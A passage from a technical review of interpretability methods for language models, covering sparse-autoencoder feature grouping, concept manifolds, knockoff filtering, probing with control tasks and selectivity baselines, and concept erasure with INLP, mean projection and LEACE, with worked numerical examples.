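Figures like these rule out chance, but they do not measure how closely the two groupings match. The random directions control only for the possibility that geometry has nothing to do with co-firing, and they leave open why features fire together. Code differs from parliamentary debate on almost every line, so a "code" group could consist of detectors for brackets, semicolons and keywords. The link between angle and phi is weaker in layer 0, where many features correspond to single tokens, than in layer 12. This counts against a purely lexical explanation, since processing in context seems to strengthen the link. A more direct control would be to group the tokens themselves by the blocks they appear in together and check how much of the same structure appears.

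The 256-token block size also determines what kind of group can form. Most blocks of Python contain both integers and strings, so a feature for integers and a feature for strings would fire in the same blocks and join the same group. Grouping by block is therefore useful for finding topics but not types. Counting by token instead of by block does not solve the problem. If the two features each fired on 100 of 1,000 tokens and never on the same one, phi would be −10,000/90,000 = −0.11, which is close to the score of 0 for unrelated features.

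### Concepts that need several features

Some properties do not fit on a single direction. The days of the week form a cycle, but a line has two ends, so no single direction can keep every day next to both of its neighbours. A natural way to represent the days is to place day j, counting from Monday as 0, at the point (cos 2πj/7, sin 2πj/7) on a circle. Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, 0.62, and only the second distinguishes them. Moving two days forward is a rotation by two sevenths of a turn from any starting day.

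Joshua Engels and colleagues found a circle representing the days of the week in the activations of language models, and groups of SAE features that together reconstruct it. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes their interventions as showing that the model computes with the whole subspace, not with any one direction in it. Someone who inspected the features one at a time would see a detector for Monday, perhaps another for weekends, and no sign of the cycle.

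In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) ask how SAEs handle such shapes, which they call manifolds. They found curves and surfaces for days, years, temperatures, ages and colours in layer 19 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved activations gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" tokens to the centre of the "Thursday" tokens, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. This suggests that the model uses the shape, but does not show where the shape comes from. It may come from patterns in text, where names of neighbouring days occur near each other, and Bhalla and colleagues build on work that derives such shapes from regularities in the data.

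An SAE could represent the weekday circle compactly, with a small fixed set of features whose decoder vectors span the circle's plane, or it could tile the circle, with each feature firing only on its own stretch. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on 500 million tokens and found that the number of features needed to reconstruct each shape was well above the dimension of the space that contained it. The features tiled the shapes redundantly, with many covering overlapping stretches. For years, most of the SAEs had features that fired on every tenth year, as well as features for the decade. Years ten apart share a last digit, which is part of how a year is written, so the features for years mix surface form with the quantity that the year expresses.

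These results bear directly on how to group features. Two features that span a plane may be at right angles, and two that tile distant parts of a circle may point in opposite directions, so the angle between them is a poor guide to whether they belong together. Features that tile a shape also exclude one another, which, as the example with integers and strings shows, phi barely registers. Bhalla and colleagues therefore fitted an Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets. It sets sᵢ to +1 if feature i fires and −1 if it does not, and gives each pattern of firing the probability

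p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of features. The term hᵢ absorbs how often a feature fires overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two features once the others are taken into account. A strongly positive J indicates features that work together, and a strongly negative one indicates features that divide a shape between them. Both count as reasons to put the features in one group.

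Bhalla and colleagues tested which measures could correctly sort nine features, the three most important each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising links and the probability that one feature fires given that another does both succeeded, but decoder angle failed. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, but the scales are very different. A broad group of code features can occupy its own region of the space even if angles inside that region are a poor guide to which features describe weekdays. The test was also small. On the whole dictionary, the Ising method recovered the groups for temperature, colours and political bias without supervision, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still call such grouping a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the links less clear.

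### Neurons and layers in models of code

Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, grouped individual neurons by programming language. They studied Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript. They scored each neuron for each language by multiplying the size of its activation by the size of the gradient and averaging the product over code samples. The gradient measures how much the model's prediction error changes when the activation changes slightly. A neuron counted as specific to a language if its score for that language was at least 1.5 times its score for any other and ranked in the top 1%.

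Fewer than 0.7% of the neurons in Llama qualified. Yin and colleagues then set the neurons in each group to zero and had the model write programs, counting a problem as solved if at least one of three attempts passed all the unit tests. The table gives the share of problems that Llama solved in each group's own language.

| Language | Neurons in the group | Intact model | Group set to zero | Same number of random neurons set to zero |
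|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 2,290 | 47.6% | 6.7% | 31.1% |
| Java | 1,008 | 49.4% | 27.4% | 51.2% |
| Python | 4,656 | 46.3% | 7.9% | 37.8% |
| Go | 315 | 34.8% | 4.3% | 32.9% |
| JavaScript | 1,148 | 40.9% | 23.2% | 40.2% |

Activation times gradient approximates how much the error changes when a neuron is set to zero, so the method selects neurons whose removal should hurt performance. Comparing them with random neurons is therefore a weak test. The effects on other languages are more informative. Without the 315 Go neurons, Llama still solved 44.5% of the Python problems. Without the Python neurons, it solved only 9.2% of the JavaScript problems, fewer than it solved without the JavaScript neurons. In Qwen, removing the Python neurons hardly affected JavaScript. The groups are thus specific to a language in some cases but not in others. In any case, neurons that track a program's language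 are not evidence of a hidden abstraction, because keywords and punctuation reveal the language almost immediately.

In the other half of the study, Yin and colleagues looked for layers that represent what a program does regardless of how it is written. They replaced the variable names in each function with random strings, confirmed that the function still passed its tests, and used cosine similarity to compare its average activation over all tokens before and after the change. They made the same comparison between solutions to one problem in different programming languages. Both similarities were highest, or nearly so, in layers 8–15 of Llama and 31–43 of Qwen, which they call concept layers. They also trained a linear classifier to predict each token's role in the program's syntax tree, and it was least accurate at layer 9 of Llama and layer 36 of Qwen, both within these ranges.

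The similarity score covers only matching programs, which weakens the inference. If the activations of all programs became more alike in the middle layers, matching pairs would score higher there even if those layers did not represent what the programs compute. The score is not compared with that of unrelated programs at the same layer. Yin and colleagues report that activations from the concept layers work well for detecting code clones, which requires placing equivalent programs closer together than unrelated ones, so a general rise in similarity is less likely to be the whole explanation. Still, solutions to the same problem can share constants, library calls and overall length, and an average over tokens would preserve much of this.

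### Features that split

The researcher chooses the number of features in an SAE, just as with the number of clusters in K-means, and this choice affects what the features are. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, describe feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces one general feature with several specialised ones. A feature for strings might become separate features for file names, error messages and dictionary keys. If so, the larger SAE would have no feature for strings even though the model might still have the abstraction. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite a result by Patrick Leask and colleagues that no set of basic features stays the same across SAE sizes.

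Muchane and colleagues build the hierarchy into the SAE by attaching a small SAE to each feature of a larger one. The small SAE operates only when its parent feature fires. The combined SAE then reconstructs the activation for "corgi" as the vector for "dog" plus a correction for the breed. On Gemma 2 2B, this design reconstructed activations better than a standard SAE. One parent feature fired on weddings and marriages, including the Serbian *svadba* and the Hindi *shaadi*, and its subfeatures separated divorce from engagement. The different spellings are good evidence that the feature doesn't group words by spelling alone, though it could reflect the similar contexts in which translations occur. The nesting is weaker evidence of a hierarchy in the model, because the design would impose some hierarchy on any data.

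Another reply, from Bhalla and colleagues, is that different sets of features can tile the same curve, just as different sets of short lines can approximate the same circle. Features may therefore change between training runs while the group they form stays much the same, which favours treating the group as the unit of interpretation. But hierarchical concepts can still be hard to separate, even with many features. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, if examples of a general concept lie both inside the region of a more specific one and on all sides of it, no set of ReLU features that must fire together can isolate the specific concept exactly.

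Researchers have thus found it hard to produce a complete, agreed list of a network's components. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved over the previous year from trying to explain networks fully towards research that could help safety work within about 18 months.

### Features that may be artefacts

With tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with any property by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method that gives each feature an artificial double. The doubles have the same correlations with one another and with the real features, but they carry no information about the property beyond what the real features contain. A classifier then has to predict the property from the features and their doubles together.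 If βⱼ is the weight it gives feature j and β̃ⱼ the weight it gives the double, the statistic is

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

A useless feature is as likely to lose to its double as to beat it. The number of features with W below −t therefore estimates how many useless ones have a W above t, and the method chooses the smallest t at which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

Here q is the share of false discoveries that the researcher will tolerate on average.

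Enkhbayar tested whether features of an SAE for Pythia-70M carry information about the sentiment of film reviews. He tested the 512 of 32,768 features with the highest average activation, using 4,096 sentences and q = 0.1. The threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 features, so at most 11 others can have had a W of −0.158 or lower. About 13 of the 129 may be false discoveries.

Enkhbayar describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlation, which is more than the test can support. A feature may reliably track opening brackets and still have nothing to do with sentiment. Splitting could also cause rejections. If three features share one signal, the classifier may give most of the weight to one of them, and the others will get little more weight than their doubles. W was on average 5.4 times larger for selected features than for rejected ones, but this adds little evidence because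 W was the basis for selecting them. The guarantee also assumes that the features have a bell-shaped distribution, whereas SAE activations are mostly zero. The test is still a useful filter for claims that a feature relates to a property, but it does not show that the model uses the feature or rule out that the feature tracks words such as "awful".

A more serious objection to SAEs as a whole comes from experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, cited in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026). In these experiments, SAEs whose encoders or decoders stayed at their random starting values did about as well as fully trained SAEs at predicting properties and editing the model's behaviour. A high score on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that training found the model's own categories. Studies of feature groups need a random SAE as a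 baseline, just as clustering studies need an untrained model.

### What a label leaves out

A label usually describes when a feature fires. To test whether it also describes what the feature does, researchers remove the feature or add more of it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that the usual test, amplifying one feature by one typical amount, is only one of many possible tests. Others vary the amount, change several features at once, or use random directions of matching size.

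In a small Qwen model, the top passages for one feature were "as an AI" disclaimers. Without intervention, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. At moderate amplification of the feature, the disclaimers gave way to the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. At higher amplification, the disclaimers disappeared entirely. With a similar feature in Gemma, the answers switched cleanly from disclaimers to a collective "we". A planned search through the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no further clean switch, mainly because text quality had already collapsed at the amplifications that changed the style. These examples show that a feature's label can fail to predict the effect of amplifying it, but not how often this happens.

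In the grid, suppressing three Qwen features together also had an effect that suppressing any one of them did not: recipes and instructions for changing a tyre kept their sentence frames, but placeholders replaced the content. This happened in 7 of 72 completions, compared with 6 of 2,400 when random directions distorted the activations by the same amount. The cosines between the three decoder vectors were only −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24, so clustering by angle would probably not have grouped them.

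Hoang and colleagues use terms from programming to draw a broader distinction. A value-like feature represents fixed information, such as the country that a city is in. A pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying whatever word followed an earlier phrase. To find pointer-like features in Gemma-2-2B, they used tasks with random or invented words and kept the features that fired on at least 90% of examples. In one task, each prompt assigns labels to sets of trigger words, and the model must give the right label. Removing nine features of one SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. With another type of SAE, the corresponding figures were 76.5% and 93.4%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the SAE.

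They then removed features one at a time and recorded how the model's score for every possible next token changed. If a feature had one fixed effect, these changes would point in the same direction in every context. Of the 239 pointer-like features, counted across tasks and SAEs, 159 did not fit any category in their scheme. Of the other 80, 74 had diffuse effects and only three had a single consistent direction. Effects confined to a few dimensions were more common among the some 10,600 value-like features with enough data. Between 14% and 36% of these features had such effects, depending on the SAE, but only 25 features had a single direction.

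A feature can track an abstraction even if its effect is diffuse. Copying "apple" and copying "car" are the same operation, but they raise the scores of different words. A feature for "this variable is a string" would probably behave in the same way. Removing it should change the model's prediction for `print(n * 2)` from 77 to 14 if n is `"7"`, and from 88 to 16 if n is `"8"`. These changes involve different tokens, so the feature would have no consistent effect on particular tokens even if it tracked the type perfectly. To recognise it, researchers would have to compare each prediction after removal with what the program would print if n were an integer.

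## Training a probe and controlling for what it learns by itself

When researchers cluster activations or group features, they find a group first and name it afterwards. With a probe, they first label a set of inputs with a property, such as "integer" or "string", and then train the probe to predict the label from the model's activations. However, the probe may learn things that the model does not represent.

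### From labelled inputs to a test score

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model tracks the type of the variable `n`. They write a few thousand programs, label each with the type of `n` at a certain line, and run them through the model without changing its weights. They save one activation from each run, so they have to choose a layer and a token. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, probed Llama-2 models for the truth of short statements and used the activation at the full stop. When they used the last word instead, the activations sometimes grouped by that word. For example, statements ending in "China" grouped together whether they were true or false.

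The researchers then train the probe on some of the examples and test it on the rest. Marks and Tegmark trained on a random 80% of a data set and tested on the other 20%. A random split is too lenient if the examples are closely related. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, saved an activation at every token of a model's written reasoning and copied each one into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. Their probe predicts whether the copied activation leads to the right answer. Activations from one chain of reasoning resemble one another, so a probe could do well by recognising a chain from its training data. They therefore divided the questions into five groups and tested the activations from each group with a probe trained on the other four. Programs that share a template also need to be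 kept in the same group.

Accuracy is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. On average, 17% of the activations from Llama 3.1 8B led to the right answer, so a probe that always predicted failure would be right 83% of the time. Mehrafarin and Konstas instead report the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 no matter how unequal the classes are, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

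### Two ways to find a direction

A linear probe scores an activation h by a weighted sum of its entries. Logistic regression turns this score into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

−(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + (α/2)‖w‖²

where yᵢ is 1 for one class and 0 for the other. The first term is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The second keeps the weights small, and the researcher sets its strength α. With more than two classes, the probe has a set of weights for each, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

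Marks and Tegmark propose a simpler alternative, the mass-mean direction, which is the difference between the average activations of the two classes:

θ = μ_A − μ_B

The score of an activation h is θ · (h − m), where m is the midpoint between the two averages. A positive score means class A.

Suppose class A has the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and class B has (1, 3) and (3, 5). The averages are (4, 2) and (2, 4), so θ is (2, −2) and m is (3, 3). The score of (3, 1) is (2, −2) · (0, −2) = 4, and the score of (5, 3) is (2, −2) · (2, 0) = 4. Both activations in class B score −4, so the probe separates the classes.

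Logistic regression would find the same direction here, but the two methods can disagree. Suppose class A is at (5, 4) and (3, 2), and class B is at (3, 4) and (1, 2). Each point in class A is a point in class B plus (2, 0). Within each class, the points differ by (2, 2), which might reflect something unrelated, such as the length of the program. The mass-mean direction is (2, 0), exactly the difference between the classes, but the scores are 4, 0, 0 and −4, so two points fall on the boundary. Logistic regression without a penalty finds the direction (1, −1), which gives scores of 1, 1, −1 and −1. It classifies all four points correctly because this direction cancels out the (2, 2) difference within each class.

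The direction that classifies best can therefore differ from the direction along which the model represents the property. For test examples from the same data set, Marks and Tegmark correct the mass-mean score to θᵀΣ⁻¹h, where Σ describes how activations vary around their class averages. This correction, which is linear discriminant analysis, improves the classification and leaves θ as the estimate of the model's own direction. The two directions can differ greatly. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared the weights of 150 logistic probes with a vector almost identical to the difference between the class averages, and the median cosine was only 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

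A multilayer probe, or MLP probe, has at least one hidden layer between the activation and the answer:

softmax(W₂ g(W₁ h))

Here g replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a probe can recognise combinations that no single direction captures. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation, x, is 2 if the value assigned to `n` contains quotation marks, and the second, y, is 2 if a conversion function surrounds the value. Each is otherwise 0. Then `7` is at (0, 0), `int("7")` at (2, 2), `"7"` at (2, 0) and `str(7)` at (0, 2). The integers and the strings both average (1, 1), so the mass-mean direction is zero, and no straight line separates the types. An MLP probe needs only two hidden units, g(x − y) and g(y − x), because their sum is 0 for both integers and 2 for both strings. But here the probe computes the type itself, from activations that record only quotation marks and conversion functions.

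### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with 97% accuracy on held-out examples may be detecting a property that the model represents. It may instead have computed or memorised the answer from other information in the activations, or be relying on a surface cue that usually accompanies the label.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for whether a probe is memorising. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives results for ELMo's first layer.

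| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weights restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large MLP can also memorise random tags for most of the vocabulary. Most words have one usual part of speech, so the MLP could get most of the real tags right by memorising them too. Its low selectivity therefore makes the 97.3% weak evidence about ELMo, though it does not prove that the MLP memorised the real tags. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity while barely reducing accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, did not help, although it was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time.

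Selectivity also complicated comparisons between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses the word's identity to make its predictions.

Random labels can also show that a probe has learned only which answers are common. In one task in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), the answer is an object's colour, one of about eight. For a Llama base model, the right colour was among an MLP probe's top ten answers 82% of the time, but a control probe with random labels reached 88%. The control probe did at least as well as the real one in all six models.

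### What the control assumes

Selectivity assumes that the model cannot represent random labels, so any success on them must come from the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a case where this reasoning fails in *Probing via Prompting*. They trained a prefix instead of a separate classifier. The prefix is a series of vectors placed before the input so that GPT-2 itself predicts the part of speech as its next token. They compared this method with ordinary probes on GPT-2 and on an untrained copy.

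| Method | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, random tags | Selectivity | Untrained copy, real tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% |
| MLP probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% |
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% |

Prompting has the worst selectivity of the methods, so it seems to learn the most by itself. But on the untrained copy it barely beats always choosing the most common tag (12.6%), which makes it seem to learn the least. Its accuracy on random tags also fell to 7.7% on the untrained copy, so its 74.5% accuracy on them with the trained model must have depended on what GPT-2 had learned. Each word always gets the same random tag, so a model that makes words easy to identify also makes random tags easy to learn. Selectivity therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and a difference in selectivity between two models or methods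 has no single explanation.

The control also requires the randomly labeled items to recur. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that control tasks suit properties of words and are harder to apply to properties of sentences. Words recur, so a probe can learn a word's random label in training and use it in the test. If each sentence or program gets its own random label and occurs only once, the probe can't learn anything in training that helps it predict the test labels, so even a powerful probe will score at chance.

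This limits the value of some recent controls. *TypeProbe* (Gorgone and Carcassi, 2026) probes models of code for eight types. It assigns control labels at random to individual tokens, in programs whose names and values are also random. The control accuracy is always close to one in eight, so selectivity is about the real accuracy minus 12.5 points. A control like this can reveal test examples that have leaked into the training data, but it does not measure how much the probe could learn by itself.

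Other controls from 2026 preserve more of the real labels' structure. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tracks a state that changes along a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Its control gives each sequence the full series of labels from another sequence, which preserves any relation between position and label. On the odd-or-even task, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, no better than a guess based on position, while the real probes scored almost 100%.

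Mehrafarin and Konstas also used two controls for position. Activations from early in a chain of reasoning lead to the right answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by estimating how far along the chain an activation came from. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. The other shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position. This control is especially informative because it keeps each position's success rate but removes every other cue to the label. For Llama, the average AUROC was 0.836 with the real labels, 0.615 with the random label for each position, and 0.552 with the shuffled labels. The probe can therefore recognise position to some extent, but the success rates of the positions explain little of its score.

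### Surface cues that random labels do not reveal

An ordinary random-label control cannot distinguish a probe that detects a property from one that detects a surface cue for it, because the random labels are unrelated to both. Suppose 500 programs assign a string in quotation marks to `n`, and 500 assign an integer without them. A probe that detects only quotation marks gets every real label right. If each program then gets a random label, the probe gets about half of them right, so its selectivity is 50 points, the highest possible. A probe that reads a representation of type gets the same scores.

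Random labels that stay fixed for each word have the same weakness. The ending "-ed" helps a probe predict a word's real part of speech but not its random tag. Hewitt and Liang's less selective MLP probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, although the correct tag was singular. They suspect that the probe combined the final "s" with signs that the word was part of a name.

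Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to predict whether two countries share a border. Accuracy was 86% and selectivity 0.34 with BERT's activations, compared with 85% and 0.36 with Word2Vec's static vectors. Both results are clearly selective, but Word2Vec learns only from word co-occurrence, so the BERT result is not evidence that BERT represents a map.

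Researchers have to change either the property or the surface cue and keep the other the same to tell them apart. The simplest way is to test on words absent from the training data, where memorised tags are useless, but the probe may still rely on similarities between new words and familiar ones. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) therefore tests probes for grammatical structure on sentences in which invented words replace real ones with the same part of speech. The invented words look like English but mean nothing, so a probe that relied on meaning, for instance the fact that dogs often chase cats, should do worse.

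For code, researchers can give variables misleading names, as Gorgone and Carcassi did, or train a probe on Java and test it on Python, whose syntax differs. They can also relabel the programs as if their commands had other meanings, train a new probe on those labels, and check whether it does equally well.

A probe can do well on one kind of text and badly on another. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) studies a probe for text that GPT-2 Medium has memorised, which includes legal licences. At the embedding layer, before the model processes any context, the probe classified 93.9% of unmemorised legal passages as memorised. At layer 21 the figure was only 14.9%, so the probe was not simply detecting legal style there. But it did classify unmemorised code as memorised, at layer 21 and at several other depths.

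Comparing a trained model with an untrained one shows how much of a probe's success depends on the model's training. In *Inside the Loop* (2026), small transformers follow a chain of links from node to node, and linear probes look for the intermediate nodes. On an untrained model, the probes stayed within 0.8 percentage points of chance, so the activations reveal the nodes only because of training. The comparison in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* was less clear, because an untrained copy of Pythia-70M produced about three fifths of the trained model's average effect (0.188 compared with 0.323). The two models also differed by layer, which an average would hide. In the untrained copy, the effect was strongest at the first layer and had disappeared by the sixth, while in the trained model it peaked at the fourth.

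*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that random guessing is the wrong baseline because it does not separate structure the model computes from structure already in the input. It compares BERT with 100 copies that keep the original word vectors but have random weights in the layers above, and counts only the improvement over these copies. This test is stricter, but, as with clusters, the improvement may reflect only a surface cue that the model learned in training.

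Subtracting a baseline's score can also hide something real. Imagine a layer that records the part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "love". It would score worse than plain word vectors, because most words are not ambiguous, but it would contain exactly the information that the word vectors lack. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore train one probe on the baseline B alone and another on the baseline together with the activation h, and report

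performance(B and h) − performance(B)

Earlier probes had suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers of RoBERTa. When Hewitt and colleagues used word vectors as the baseline, they found that only the information already available from the word fades, while the information that depends on context persists. The same method could test a probe for the type of `n`. If the baseline B includes the quotation marks in the opening line, an improvement from adding h cannot come from the quotation marks alone, but it could still come from a cue that B omits, such as the word `str`.

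### How powerful should a probe be?

The results on selectivity favour simple probes, but a simple probe may miss a property that the model represents in a complicated way. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for always using the most accurate probe. They define the goal of probing as measuring the mutual information between a property and an activation. A probe's loss gives only a lower bound on this, and a better probe gives a tighter one. Their definition removes the distinction between the probe learning the task and the activation encoding the property.

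Pimentel and colleagues also point out that a model computes its activations from the text, so the activations cannot contain more information about a property than the text does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, they contain exactly as much. An untrained model can also meet this condition, so Pimentel and colleagues doubt whether probing is a sensible way to study models.

Hewitt and colleagues reply with the example of an encrypted document, which contains the same information about its topic as the readable version but is less useful to someone without the key. A language model may do work similar to decryption when it turns text into activations. Mutual information doesn't reflect that work because it puts no limit on the computation used to extract an answer. Hewitt and colleagues therefore measure only the information that a chosen family of probes can use, and treat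 the choice of family as a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property. In the example with quotation marks and conversion functions, the activations contain no usable information about type for a linear probe and one bit for an MLP. Both figures are correct, but only success with a linear probe would suggest that the model had already combined the two cues.

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) adds the practical objection that the argument for powerful probes requires a probe that matches the true distribution of labels, which would take unlimited training data. Another option is to penalise complex probes. Barez and colleagues describe a method by Elena Voita and Ivan Titov that measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that memorises a tag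 for every word needs a long description, so it scores badly even if it is accurate.

However, simple probes can fail badly. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a linear probe correctly predicted the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions 31.9% of the time, and a probe with an attention mechanism 88.0%. An attention probe with random labels reached only 28.2%. *Reasoning Theater* takes this as evidence that the probe reads out information without doing extra computation, but even a probe that worked out the answers for itself would do badly with random labels. A better reason to trust the result is that the questions are difficult and cover many academic subjects. A small probe could hardly learn enough to answer them, though it could easily learn to combine quotation marks with a conversion function. A powerful probe is therefore most likely to compute a property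 itself when the property is easy to work out from the text, as the type of `n` usually is.

Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest probe that works and being more cautious when an MLP succeeds where a linear probe fails. But even a simple probe that passes every control shows only that the information is available, not that the model uses it. Belinkov describes experiments in which Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a property had the same value in every example, which made it useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

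## Testing use by erasing, patching and steering

A model can contain information that it cannot use. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP expands its input into 3,072 numbers, then multiplies them by a matrix to get the 768 numbers that it adds to the residual stream. A matrix of this shape maps at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, called its nullspace, to zero. If the type of `n` lay entirely in the nullspace, a probe on the 3,072 numbers could read it perfectly, but no later layer would receive it.

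Researchers test whether a model uses a property by changing its activations and observing the output. Erasure removes the property, which tests whether the model needs it. Activation patching copies in an activation from another run, which tests whether that activation is enough to change the answer. Steering adds a vector to the activations, which tests whether moving them in that direction affects the output. The results can differ because a model that stores two copies of the property may still work after one is erased, and a model may respond to steering along a direction it never otherwise uses.

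### Three ways to erase a property

In the first example with four activations, class A was at (3, 1) and (5, 3), and class B at (1, 3) and (3, 5). The direction (1, −1) separated them. To project out a direction v, subtract each activation's component along it:

h′ = h − ((h · v) / (v · v)) v

For (3, 1), both dot products are 2, so h′ = (3, 1) − (1, −1) = (2, 2). In the same way, (5, 3) becomes (4, 4), (1, 3) becomes (2, 2) and (3, 5) becomes (4, 4). Each class now has one point at (2, 2) and one at (4, 4), so no probe of any kind can separate them.

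In the second, harder example, class A was at (5, 4) and (3, 2), and class B was at (3, 4) and (1, 2). Logistic regression again found (1, −1). Projecting it out moves class A to (4.5, 4.5) and (2.5, 2.5), and class B to (3.5, 3.5) and (1.5, 1.5). Class A is still higher on average, so a new probe can do better than guessing.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) solves this by repetition. It trains a linear probe, projects out the directions the probe uses, and trains another probe on what is left, stopping when a new probe does no better than always choosing the most common class. In the example, the second round removes the only remaining direction, which also erases everything else in the activations. INLP guarantees only that the probes it has already trained will fail, and it may erase a lot of other information in the process.

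Mean projection instead removes the direction between the class averages, which here is (2, 0). One projection sends both classes to (0, 4) and (0, 2). With more than two classes, it removes one direction per class, from the average of the other classes to that class's own average. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear erasure succeeds exactly when all classes have the same average. No linear probe can then achieve a lower loss than a probe that ignores the activation. The proof covers logistic regression and other linear probes with a convex loss. For these, replacing every activation with its class average never increases the expected loss, and when the averages are equal, this replacement makes all the activations identical.

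The method LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, gives the same guarantee with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average of all activations, W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, P projects onto the rescaled directions in which the class averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. In the second example, LEACE moves class A one unit to the left and class B one unit to the right, so each class ends up with points at (2, 2) and (4, 4). Mean projection removed all variation in the first coordinate, but LEACE keeps the (2, 2) difference within each class, which might reflect something useful such as the length of the program.

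None of these methods removes information that is encoded non-linearly. In the example with quotation marks and conversion functions, integers and strings had the same mean, (1, 1), so mean projection and LEACE would change nothing. An MLP probe and the model's later layers could still recover the type.

### Does probe accuracy predict use?

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to erase six properties, including grammatical ones, from BERT's last layer, and measured how well BERT still predicted words. BERT could see the words it had to predict, so its accuracy was 94% before any erasure. As a control, the study removed as many random directions as INLP had removed.

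| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Parts of speech, fine-grained | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Parts of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
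| Ends of phrases | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Syntactic relations had the least accurate probe and the largest drop, while erasing the starts and ends of phrases caused no drop. Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and the size of the drop, but six properties are too few to rule one out. The drops also rank in the same order as the number of directions removed. Erasing syntactic relations removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations, which leaves little to predict from, whichever directions they are. The resulting drop was only 5 points larger than the drop from removing random directions, compared with 44 points larger for fine-grained parts of speech.

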